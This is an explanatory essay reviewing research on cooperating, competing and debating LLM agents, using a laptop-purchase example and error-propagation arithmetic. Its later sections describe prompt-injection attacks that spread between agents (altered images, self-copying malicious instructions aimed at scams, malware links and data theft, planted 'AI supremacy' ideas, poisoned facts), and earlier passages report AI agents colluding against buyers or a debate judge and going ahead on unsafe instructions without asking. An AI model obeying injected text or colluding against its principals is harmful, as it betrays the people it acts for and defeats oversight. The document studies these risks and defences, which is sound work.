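# Cooperation, Competition and Debate Between AI Agents, and the Trust Risks of Each

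## The three patterns and what each asks us to trust

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose messages or actions affect one another. Computer scientists have studied such systems for decades, mostly using robots, trading programs or players in simulated games. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also built them from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An agent in these newer systems is a language model that uses tools, a memory and messages to work towards a goal over many steps. It might search the web, write and run code, or ask another agent for help.

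An agent usually acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "principal" this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and they acknowledge that the line between an "agent" and an "AI system" is not always clear. Several agents can share one principal, as when a firm splits a job among them. They can also have different principals, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent do, and then no single principal sets all the goals.

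AI agents interact in three broad ways. In cooperation, they share a goal. In competition, one agent's gain can be another's loss. In debate, they argue over an answer, which is then settled by consensus, a vote or a judge. People have a different reason to trust the result in each case, so their trust can be misplaced in different ways.

### Agents, messages and payoffs

The notation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps to keep these cases apart. The paper describes a system of N agents. At each step, agent i observes part of the world, reads the messages that have reached it and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that turns this history into probabilities over its possible next actions. A function C(i, j, t) equals 1 if agent i can send a message to agent j at time t, and 0 if it cannot. The pattern of ones and zeros is the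 system's topology. Each agent also has a utility function uᵢ, which gives its payoff for every combination of state and actions. A separate system-level objective, U, measures how well the whole system does.

Because uᵢ and U are separate, every agent can do well by its own measure while U falls.

The topology matters because it determines which agents a mistake can reach. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists four common layouts: layers of agents, direct contact between peers, a central coordinator, and a shared pool of messages from which each agent takes what is relevant to it. An error moves through a chain one agent at a time, but it can reach every agent at once if they can all write to each other.

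The utility function is an idealisation when the agent is a language model. Designers typically write the goal into the model's instructions as ordinary sentences, which leave room for interpretation. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, point out that agents can conflict because they read a shared objective differently.

### What passes between the agents, and what settles the matter

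Cooperating agents mostly send each other plans, facts, unfinished drafts and requests for the next piece of work, and the outcome is the combined result. Definitions differ on how much the agents must have in common. Hammond and colleagues' strictest case requires identical preferences over outcomes, which two members of a team that wins or loses together have, but two athletes who both want the same gold medal do not. Tran and colleagues count agents as cooperating when their separate objectives combine into a collective one. This looser definition is closer to how people build these systems, and it leaves more room for conflict between the agents.

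Competing agents send bids, offers, threats and claims about themselves, but often they only watch each other. Tran and colleagues describe a simulation in which two agents each run a restaurant and compete for 50 customers. Each agent sees its rival's menu, customer numbers and reviews from the day before. The rules of the market or game determine the outcome, which in this simulation depends on where the customers choose to eat.

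In debate, the agents' messages contain arguments. Debate is easy to confuse with cooperation. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, defines debate as requiring at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single agent reflecting on its own answer, one-way feedback, and groups of agents that do separate subtasks and pass the results along.

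### One purchase, three ways

Suppose a firm needs 200 laptops and hands the purchase to agents.

The firm could split the job among four agents. One asks the departments what they need, a second finds models that fit, a third reads the warranties and a fourth places the order. All four have the same principal, and the firm means each agent's payoff to rise and fall with U, the value of the laptops less their cost. Suppose the first agent writes down 8 gigabytes of memory when the engineers asked for 32. The second finds excellent 8-gigabyte laptops, the third confirms that the warranty is sound, and the fourth gets the order in on time. These three agents do their work perfectly, but the firm ends up with 200 laptops that its engineers cannot use.

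The firm could invite bids instead. Three sellers each send an agent, and the lowest price for a fixed specification wins. If a laptop costs every seller $700, the winner earns its price minus $700 on each machine, and the losers earn nothing. As long as each agent expects the others to undercut it, bids fall towards $700. If all three hold at $900, the firm pays $40,000 more than it needed to, and the sellers can share the extra profit over many such orders. They can do this without an agreement or any messages, if each sees what the others charged last time and learns that undercutting brings retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion.

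Or the firm could narrow the choice to two suppliers and assign an agent to argue for each. One agent stresses price and the other stresses repair records. They answer each other for a few rounds, and then the purchasing manager or a third model decides. The firm is trusting that the better case will also be the more persuasive one. If it instead asked five agents to discuss the question and vote, it would be trusting that the five do not all have the same blind spot.

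### A claim with thin support

That these patterns carry different risks is a claim already in the literature. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents*, write that interactions between agents take patterns such as cooperation, competition and debate, and that these differ significantly in their nature and in their risks to trustworthiness. Their framework, TrustAgent, splits trustworthiness into five dimensions. Applied to the laptops, they look like this:

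| Dimension | What it covers | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harmful actions and outputs, including under attack | No agent pays a fraudulent invoice |
| Privacy | Protecting users' data, including from leaks between agents | The sellers' agents do not learn the firm's budget |
| Truthfulness | Accurate information that stays accurate as agents pass it on | The memory requirement reaches the last agent unchanged |
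| Fairness | Impartial treatment and an equitable share of resources | No seller gets a private look at rival bids |
| Robustness | Stable performance under change, uncertainty and attack | The purchase survives a supplier's website going down |

The dimensions are useful as a checklist, but the claim about the patterns rests on only two citations. Yu and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues for the difference in risks, and a 2005 review by Panait and Luke for the list of patterns. That review covers learning in cooperative systems and long predates agents built on language models.

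Yu and colleagues then sort attacks by technique. In a "cooperative attack", several malicious agents work together against a target, and in an "infectious attack", the harm spreads from one agent to the next. "Cooperative" here describes the attackers, not how the victims were interacting. Debate appears mainly as a defence, in which agents check one another's reasoning. Yu and colleagues call the evaluation of trust between agents "still in its infancy". The claim is therefore plausible, but it is a hypothesis that the cited report does not establish.

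### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failure modes by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' objectives are the same, overlapping or completely opposed.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together well. Hammond and colleagues illustrated this by training two copies of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned the American convention of yielding to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each copy followed its training.

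The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals where someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all qualify. An example is GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

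Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and it typically harms a third party. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. The software was far simpler than a language model. The evidence of collusion is the rise in margins itself, and Hammond and colleagues consider that evidence strong.

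They expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. They don't expect the other two to ease, because in those cases the agents' objectives differ from the outcome people want, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively.

The three modes do not match the three patterns one to one, and collusion shows this most clearly. Competing sellers' agents can collude, but Hammond and colleagues say that agents with complementary interests can too, when they do something together that people didn't want. For example, the firm's four purchasing agents might all skip a compliance check to finish on time. Collusion can also happen in debate. Some proposals for overseeing advanced AI, including the debate scheme that Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018, depend on the models not cooperating, and two debaters can collude against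 the judge by not pointing out each other's weak points.

Conflict is not the same as competition either. The models that emptied the lake were competitors, in that each agent's catch left less for the rest, and the trouble was that they cooperated too little. Laptop sellers have similarly mixed motives, but the buyer wants them to keep competing. An observer cannot tell from the agents' payoffs alone whether more cooperation would be good, because that depends on who else would be harmed.

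Debate has no failure mode of its own in this scheme. Five honest agents that share the goal of finding the right answer can still talk one another into the wrong one. Miscoordination could be stretched to cover this case, since the agents miss a shared goal, but their actions fit together and the problem is that they agreed. Hammond and colleagues treat related problems, such as errors that spread through a network or that similar models share, as "risk factors" largely independent of incentives. Huang and colleagues give the case its own category, collective-cognition failures, in which a majority or an apparent authority outweighs the evidence. Their other main categories are the exploitation of incentives and the lack of any means to pause, clarify or replan.

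### Where debate belongs

Surveys of the field disagree about debate too. Guo and colleagues treat it as one of three ways agents communicate, alongside cooperation and competition. Tran and colleagues use cooperation, competition and "coopetition", in which agents collaborate on some things and compete on others. They list debate as an example of competition but add that it can still serve a collective goal. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) also lists coopetition alongside competition. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses cooperation, competition and a mixed class. It puts most debate under cooperation, as a way for agents to test each other's claims before they converge, but it puts a system built for competitive debate with humans under competition.

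Motger and colleagues find "no widely accepted definition" of debate and compare three influential ones from the early literature. Du and colleagues had agents work towards a common final answer, Chan and colleagues did not require consensus, and Liang and colleagues had agents argue tit for tat under a judge. In practice, most published systems follow a narrow template in which every agent sees every other agent's messages in full and a vote decides the outcome. Motger and colleagues attribute this to convention more than to systematic comparison. A finding about "debate" may therefore be a finding about that template.

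Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate payoffs from procedure. Cooperation and competition describe how the agents' payoffs relate, while debate is a procedure for reaching an answer and can be used with either kind of payoff. In an example from Tran and colleagues, two agents compete to persuade a judge, who cooperates with both to reach a decision. The firm's two advocates could each earn a reward for winning, or both earn one for a good purchase, and the transcripts might look much the same. We still treat debate separately because the reason for believing its result is different.

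### Three assumptions

Put together, these distinctions suggest a reading in which each pattern depends on an assumption of its own.

Cooperating agents have to trust that their peers' messages are sound and that they all share the same aims. Splitting a job saves effort only if the agents do not redo each other's work, so each must accept much of what the others report without checking it. Either assumption can fail on its own. An agent that shares the group's aims can still make an honest mistake, like the wrong memory figure, while an agent that has a side goal or is controlled by an outsider may send messages that look sound.

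Competition requires less trust in any one agent. The firm need not believe that a seller's agent is generous or candid about its costs, because the risk of losing the sale keeps the price down. But the firm does need the rivals to decide independently and follow the rules, so that they win with a better offer rather than by making false claims or sabotaging another bid.

Independence may be harder to achieve than it sounds. Hammond and colleagues note that agents built on the same model might avoid conflict by reasoning, "my opponent will likely make the same choice as I", and cooperating for that reason alone. If three sellers all run the same model, the same reasoning could hold the price at $900.

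A debate can be settled by the agents themselves, through a vote or consensus, or by a judge. Relying on a vote or consensus means assuming that the agents' errors are independent. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all err on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding a hundred more agents like them would not help. Agents that read each other's answers may correct their mistakes or copy them. When a judge decides, the debaters' errors matter less, but we have to assume that truth is easier to defend than falsehood in front of that judge, which is an open empirical question.

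The last two patterns require different kinds of independence. Competing agents need to make their decisions independently, while a vote is reliable only if the voters' errors are independent. Agents can make the same mistake without trying to collude.

If this reading is right, breaking a pattern's own assumption should spoil its results even when the agents are capable and mean well. The reading would be of little use if a shared fault, such as weak models or careless instructions, explained most of the failures in all three patterns.

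## How cooperating agents divide work and pass on mistakes

Agents that split a job rarely see the whole of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this drawback a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one running record, while a team has to compress that record into messages and loses some of the information. The way the team is arranged affects where this loss occurs.

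### A chain of handoffs

In a chain, the first agent sees the principal's request, and each later agent sees only what the one before it passed on. In the laptop purchase, the first agent might read forty emails from the departments and pass on half a page of specifications. The second agent cannot know that the engineers mentioned video editing, or that one department never replied, because the specifications include neither fact. The last agent sees only a model number and a quantity.

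*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists four kinds of handoff fault from an earlier work, AgentAsk. A data gap is a missing detail, such as the department that never replied. Referential drift happens when a phrase like "the standard model" means something else to the next agent. Signal corruption would cover the 32 gigabytes that turned into 8. A capability gap means that the receiving agent can't carry out the request.

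Meaning can also shift a little each time information passes from one agent to another. Huang and colleagues call this semantic drift and include it among the 15 scenarios they simulated. They attribute it to the structure of the workflow, not to incentives.

An agent can also pass on a conclusion without passing on the doubts about it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

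Errors move along a chain one agent at a time. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) confirmed this by putting a small, traceable error into the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents had adopted it after each message. A check between the third and fourth agents would therefore protect the fourth agent and all those after it.

### The arithmetic of ten steps

Suppose each agent in a ten-step chain gets its step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, one wrong step spoils the result, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. A twenty-step chain succeeds 35.8% of the time. For the ten-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each agent would have to get its step right about 99.5% of the time, which means making roughly a tenth as many errors.

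The 60% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. The chain succeeds 95% of the time if all the errors fall on the same few difficult jobs, but only 50% if no two errors fall on the same job. In real chains, agents also correct some mistakes, since a later agent may notice that a number looks odd.

The obvious remedy is a checker after each step. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theorem for a related case where several agents work on separate subtasks and a central hub catches each error with a fixed probability d. If an agent errs with probability p, the probability that it makes an error and the hub misses it is p(1 − d). The same formula applies to a chain if someone fixes every error the checker catches and the checker never rejects good work. A checker that catches 80% of errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, so the ten-step chain succeeds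 90.4% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the hub's detection rate stays about the same across subtasks. That is doubtful if the checker and the worker run on the same model. Suppose the checker misses the half of the worker's errors that it would also make itself, but still catches 80% of the rest. Now 3% of steps go wrong unnoticed.

| Checking after each step | Errors that survive, per step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
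|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59.9% |
| One checker that catches 80% of all errors | 1% | 90.4% |
| Two such checkers, independent of each other | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| One checker that is blind to half of the errors and catches 80% of the rest | 3% | 73.7% |
| Two checkers with that same blind spot | 2.6% | 76.8% |

Adding more checkers of the last kind cannot raise the chain above 77.6%, because they all miss the shared errors. The firm might not notice this if it tests its checker on planted errors that the model happens to be good at spotting. It would then measure a detection rate of 80% and expect the result in the second row of the table, but get the one in the fourth.

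Instructions can also create a blind spot. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the correct plan from clinical guidelines, the third played a senior clinician who preferred a wrong one, the fourth audited the case and the fifth wrote the final plan. The chain never chose the wrong plan in ten runs. The researchers then told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, while noting that authorities may be wrong, and the chain chose the wrong plan in all ten runs. The auditor's job covered only procedural matters such as allergies and dosage errors, so it was not a full check on the reasoning, but it had backed the correct plan before the instructions changed.

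### A coordinator with workers

A coordinator sees the whole request, divides it among workers and combines their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that works this way: one agent plans the research from a user's question and creates other agents to search in parallel. Each worker sees only its assignment and what it finds. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, workers don't write to each other, so a worker reading about a laptop's warranty would not learn that another worker had already ruled out that laptop unless the coordinator passed it on.

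The coordinator can lose information when it writes the assignments and again when it condenses the reports. The first loss is harder to repair because the workers never saw the original request. Suppose the firm asks for "standard laptops for the new staff". One worker may look for the cheapest machines and another for the model the firm already uses. Huang and colleagues tested for this problem, which they call a clarification failure. The agent that receives the request concentrates on turning it into instructions that others can carry out, and overlooks its ambiguity.

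Huang and colleagues found that agents performed worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents with very clear assignments did well by following them, and agents with very vague ones did well by working out a division of labour themselves. Half-specified roles caused the most trouble because the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with the constraints they had been given. Adding a little detail to a vague brief could therefore make the results worse.

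Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when conditions change after work has started. Agents kept following outdated or unsafe instructions when they should have asked for confirmation. More capable agents could sometimes adapt beyond their roles, but this only partly made up for having no way to stop and ask. The researchers designed these simulations to bring out particular failures, so the results show that the failures can happen but give little idea of how common they are elsewhere.

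### Peers with a shared board

Peer agents have no coordinator to assign work, so each one reads a shared board or forum, chooses a task and posts what it has done. In principle every agent can see everything on the board, so much less information should be lost between agents. Anything an agent doesn't post is still lost, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that groups of agents often fail to use facts that only one member holds.

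Agents may also duplicate each other's work, a failure that Huang and colleagues tested and link to ambiguous instructions about roles. Anthropic's experiments suggest a further cause, which is that agents with the same model and the same instructions tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents built on the same model came online together to make a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, and over half set out to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. A board does not prevent agents from making the same choice if they choose before reading it.

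Some disagreements need a decision, which a board doesn't provide. When Huang and colleagues gave agents incompatible norms and had them negotiate, an agent that only summarised everyone's position could not break the deadlock. A group of peers may therefore need an arbitrator with the power to decide, which makes it a little more like a team with a coordinator.

An error that reaches many peers at once also becomes more persuasive through repetition. In the model used by *From Spark to Fire*, each neighbour that has already accepted an error raises the chance that the next agent accepts it too. If each such neighbour has an independent 20% chance of persuading an agent, four of them together have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). This holds for both honest mistakes and deliberately corrupted messages.

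### Which failures turn up in the records

Simulations like these start with a chosen failure and set up the conditions for it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead analysed how seven popular multi-agent systems handled more than 200 tasks. With help from six expert annotators, they sorted the failures they found into 14 failure modes. The systems mostly ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now several generations old.

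In the latest version of the study, 44.2% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32.35% from misalignment between agents and 23.5% from poor checking of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes these shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, apparently from an earlier version, but the order is the same. These are shares of the failures that the annotators found, so they don't measure how often a team fails.

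The design category counts against the idea that cooperation fails mainly because agents trust each other's messages. It includes disobeying the task's specification, which accounts for 11.8% of all failures, and an agent working alone could do that just as easily. Careless instructions and weak models probably explain a good part of this category.

The misalignment category fits the idea better, though it includes little deliberate secrecy. Agents withheld information in 0.8% of failures and ignored another agent's input in 1.9%. They more often went ahead without asking for clarification (6.8%) or strayed from the task (7.4%). This agrees with what Huang and colleagues saw in their simulations.

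Many of the systems had checkers, but Cemri and colleagues found them superficial. A checker might confirm that a program compiled without testing whether it did what the user wanted. Incorrect verification made up 9.1% of failures. The researchers tried repairing the systems and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. Better design therefore helps, but these gains are modest for systems that failed often.

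Checking still seems to matter with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents running on models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. Better checking would not necessarily have prevented those failures, since a difficult task can cause both the worker and the checker to fail.

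### When extra agents help

Counting a team's failures doesn't show whether one agent would have done better alone. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

Kim and colleagues tested five arrangements: a single agent; independent agents working in parallel, with an aggregator that joined their answers without comparing them; a coordinator with workers; peers who could all write to each other; and a hybrid of the coordinator and peer arrangements. They did not test a pure chain, and their peer arrangement only approximates a shared board because the peers debated towards a consensus.

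| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, then, teams gained almost nothing despite much more communication, but results varied widely between tasks. On a benchmark of work for entry-level financial analysts, using a coordinator with workers raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Separate workers could study regulatory news, company filings and operations without waiting for one another.

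On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, from 39% worse for the hybrid team to 70% worse for independent agents. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. A team with a coordinator spent its budget on messages about the same task. The coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

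Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, the drawbacks of adding agents tend to outweigh the benefits. This rule matched the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on two tests of software engineering and command-line work. One exception was a test of common office tasks, where a single agent averaged 62.9% and agents working as peers still improved on that by 5.6%. The threshold is better treated as a rule of thumb, because it comes from an interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents that Kim and colleagues downgrade to a "directional pattern" after accounting for having only six benchmarks.

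The error factors in the table estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the agents failed. Independent agents have a factor of 17.2, but they failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for a single agent, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues' task-level estimates run from about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem on failure probabilities, but these factors cannot be the increases in failure probability that the theorem describes. Under the theorem, independent agents can multiply the chance of failure by at most the number of agents, and the teams behind these figures had at most four members.

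The arrangements differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. Single agents left out context they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 8.3% with a coordinator, 11.2% with peers and 24.1% with independent agents, which supports having an agent compare the workers' results. But adding more communication channels did not keep helping, because coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what, rose from 1.8% with a coordinator and 3.2% with peers to 12.4% in the hybrid.

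These results come from a tight budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Matching the budgets is the fair way to test whether cooperation is worth the tokens it uses, but it leaves a team little room to talk. The results are weaker evidence about groups that can use millions of tokens.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws, and a badly built game

Anthropic gave a group of 45 cooperating agents a shared forum, a virtual machine each and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

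The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic says, the two methods look comparable in tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

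Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects this sort of cooperation to prevail in future. That may be right, but the group, unlike the independent agents, was also free to search wherever it liked. A test of unconnected agents with the same freedom would show how much the forum contributed.

Searching for flaws also suits cooperation unusually well, because an agent that misses one does not spoil anyone else's work, so the ten-step arithmetic doesn't apply. It applies much more closely when agents build on each other's code. Anthropic tried this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents make a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and players could hardly understand the interfaces.

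Anthropic tracked how many of their proposed changes agents merged into the shared code, and how much they worked on files that other agents had also written. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents have learned to work together or that they avoid each other's files.

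Anthropic also varied the instructions. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of the teams to form, and gave the rest a chief executive agent whose assignments everyone had to accept. These variations made little difference to the games, although Cemri and colleagues' repairs had suggested that better design could improve a team's results.

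## How false and malicious messages spread among cooperating agents

When one agent hands work to another, it can pass on a lie or a command that an outsider has planted, just as it can pass on an honest mistake. Cooperation makes this easier because agents that split a job accept much of one another's reports without checking them.

Language models add to the problem because they receive the principal's instructions, another agent's report and the contents of a web page all as text, with nothing that firmly separates information from instructions. A model may therefore follow a command in material it was only supposed to read, a failure that Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing instructions in something the agent will read.

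In the laptop purchase, a web page about warranties might contain an instruction to favour one supplier. The agent that checks warranties may follow the instruction and also copy it into its report. The ordering agent then gets the instruction from an agent it works with, although it never opened the page.

### A simple model of contagion

Researchers have borrowed a model from the study of infectious disease to describe this kind of spread. Let c be the share of agents that currently carry a bad message. In each round, carriers pass it on at rate b, and a fraction g of the carriers drop it, perhaps because someone corrects them or because the message falls out of their memory. The share then changes at the rate

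dc/dt = b c(1 − c) − g c.

The first term contains (1 − c) because a carrier can only convert an agent that doesn't yet carry the message. When carriers are rare, (1 − c) is close to 1 and their share grows at a rate of about b − g. If b is at most g, the message dies out. Otherwise, growth slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and stops when b(1 − c) = g, or c = 1 − g/b.

With b = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the share of agents carrying the message levels off at 80%. If 1% carry it at the start, the share reaches 40% after about 11 rounds.

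Because of this threshold, a small difference between filters can have a large effect. A filter that blocks 80% of transmissions lowers b to 0.1, which equals g, and the message dies out. A filter that blocks 70% leaves b at 0.15, and a third of the agents end up as carriers.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, used a version of this model in which agents chat in random pairs. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers, and only the asker can pass on the infection. Since half the agents are askers in any round, the spread term is halved:

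dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

β is the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy answerer, and γ is the recovery rate. The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, that share is 60%. It would be 80% if each carrier had twice as many chances to spread the infection.

The number of rounds needed to infect a population of agents grows with the logarithm of its size. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

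Both versions assume that agents meet at random, that the rates stay constant and that a recovered agent is as easy to infect as before. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a small team with fixed roles, so the model is more useful for showing what a defence has to achieve than for predicting how many agents will become infected.

### The first demonstrations, in 2024

Gu and colleagues tested their model on agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that handles both images and text. Each agent kept an album of recent images and chose one to share in each chat. They placed a specially altered image in one agent's album. In groups of 256 agents, at least about 98% were producing a preset harmful sentence by round 24.

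The researchers also simulated one million agents, and almost all succumbed before round 32. To save computation, they started with 1,024 infected agents instead of one. By their formula, starting with one would have added roughly 14 rounds or more, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

An agent recovers when newer images push the altered one out of its album, so agents with smaller albums recover faster. In round 16, between 78% and 90% of agents were producing the harmful sentence when albums held ten images, compared with between 44% and 56% when they held two.

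Text alone did not infect any agents in *Agent Smith*, but Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, got malicious text to spread among agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The first agent in a chain read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained a malicious instruction. In one version, the instruction also made each agent copy it to the next agent. The attacks were meant to spread scams, false content or links to malware, or to steal (synthetic) personal data.

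When agents saw only part of the message history, the copying version succeeded about 20% less often than when they saw all of it, because a single agent that failed to pass the message on would stop it from spreading further. The version without copying had trouble getting past two agents.

GPT-4o was not safer than the weaker GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-4o that failed did so mostly because it ignored them, whereas GPT-3.5 more often garbled the instruction or did nothing. But when GPT-4o accepted a malicious instruction, it carried it out more reliably than GPT-3.5 did.

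Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs and one of them started out infected. The infection reached every agent in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns on average, and every agent in a town of 50 after about 11. A town five times as large therefore took little more than twice as long to infect, roughly as the contagion model predicts. If the agents' memory systems rated the malicious message as unimportant, the infection died out after three turns.

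Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5% on its own, because a model can still obey a malicious message that is labelled. Combining labels with an instruction never to modify the user's request brought the success rate down to 3%, and combining them with special marks on agents' messages brought it to zero.

That zero may not hold against an adapted attack. The special marks, used without labels, also stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through once the researchers adapted the attack.

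### What newer models resist

The models in those experiments are now old, and several recent ones resist much better. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared coding project and planted an idea in one of them, along with the aim of spreading it. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans, and the researchers used an automated search to find versions that spread well. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

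The AI supremacy idea spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model, so capability can't fully explain this, and differences in training probably matter too. Benign ideas spread much more widely, including among Haiku agents.

The team was also better protected when the first agent with the idea could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Few of the remaining agents adopted the idea in that case.

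In a second experiment, agents met briefly in pairs and kept only their files between sessions. If a carrier infects each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread when carriers meet more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 20%. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because in both cases each carrier must create more than one new carrier before it stops spreading the idea.

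Ideas often changed as agents passed them on. In one chain, a claim about American dominance turned into a note about the computer infrastructure the agents ran on. So a message can keep spreading even when it no longer serves the purpose of whoever planted it.

Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited. The warning is easy to add and seems worth using, but Lee and Tiwari's marks also looked perfect until someone adapted the attack. A warning could also make agents doubt honest agents.

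Changes to the system around the model also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of prompt injection on a system of six agents, and four defences together lowered the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Even at that lower rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

### False facts are harder to stop than commands

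The defences so far mostly try to keep agents from obeying instructions from the wrong source. They do much less against false facts. If the warranty agent wrongly reports that a supplier covers batteries for five years, the message contains no command, and the ordering agent is supposed to use it. Nothing in the message's form shows that the claim is false, so someone has to check the warranty.

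Ju, Wang and colleagues tested this with three small open models in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024). They altered one agent's model so that it contained false information, such as the wrong sport for a baseball player, and tended to back up its claims with evidence. All the agents in the group chat, including the altered one, had ordinary, harmless instructions.

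On one set of facts, the other agents never gave the false answer without the chat, but gave it in 38% to 51% of cases after the chat, depending on the model. On a second set, they gave it in 22% to 43% of cases after the chat. Offensive false claims spread less, at about 10% to 18%, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

Fabricated evidence made some models much more likely to repeat a false answer. Vicuna 7B repeated the false answer 48% of the time when the researchers simply stated it, and 87% of the time when they added supporting evidence that the model itself had made up. Gemma 7B accepted 96% of the false claims even without evidence.

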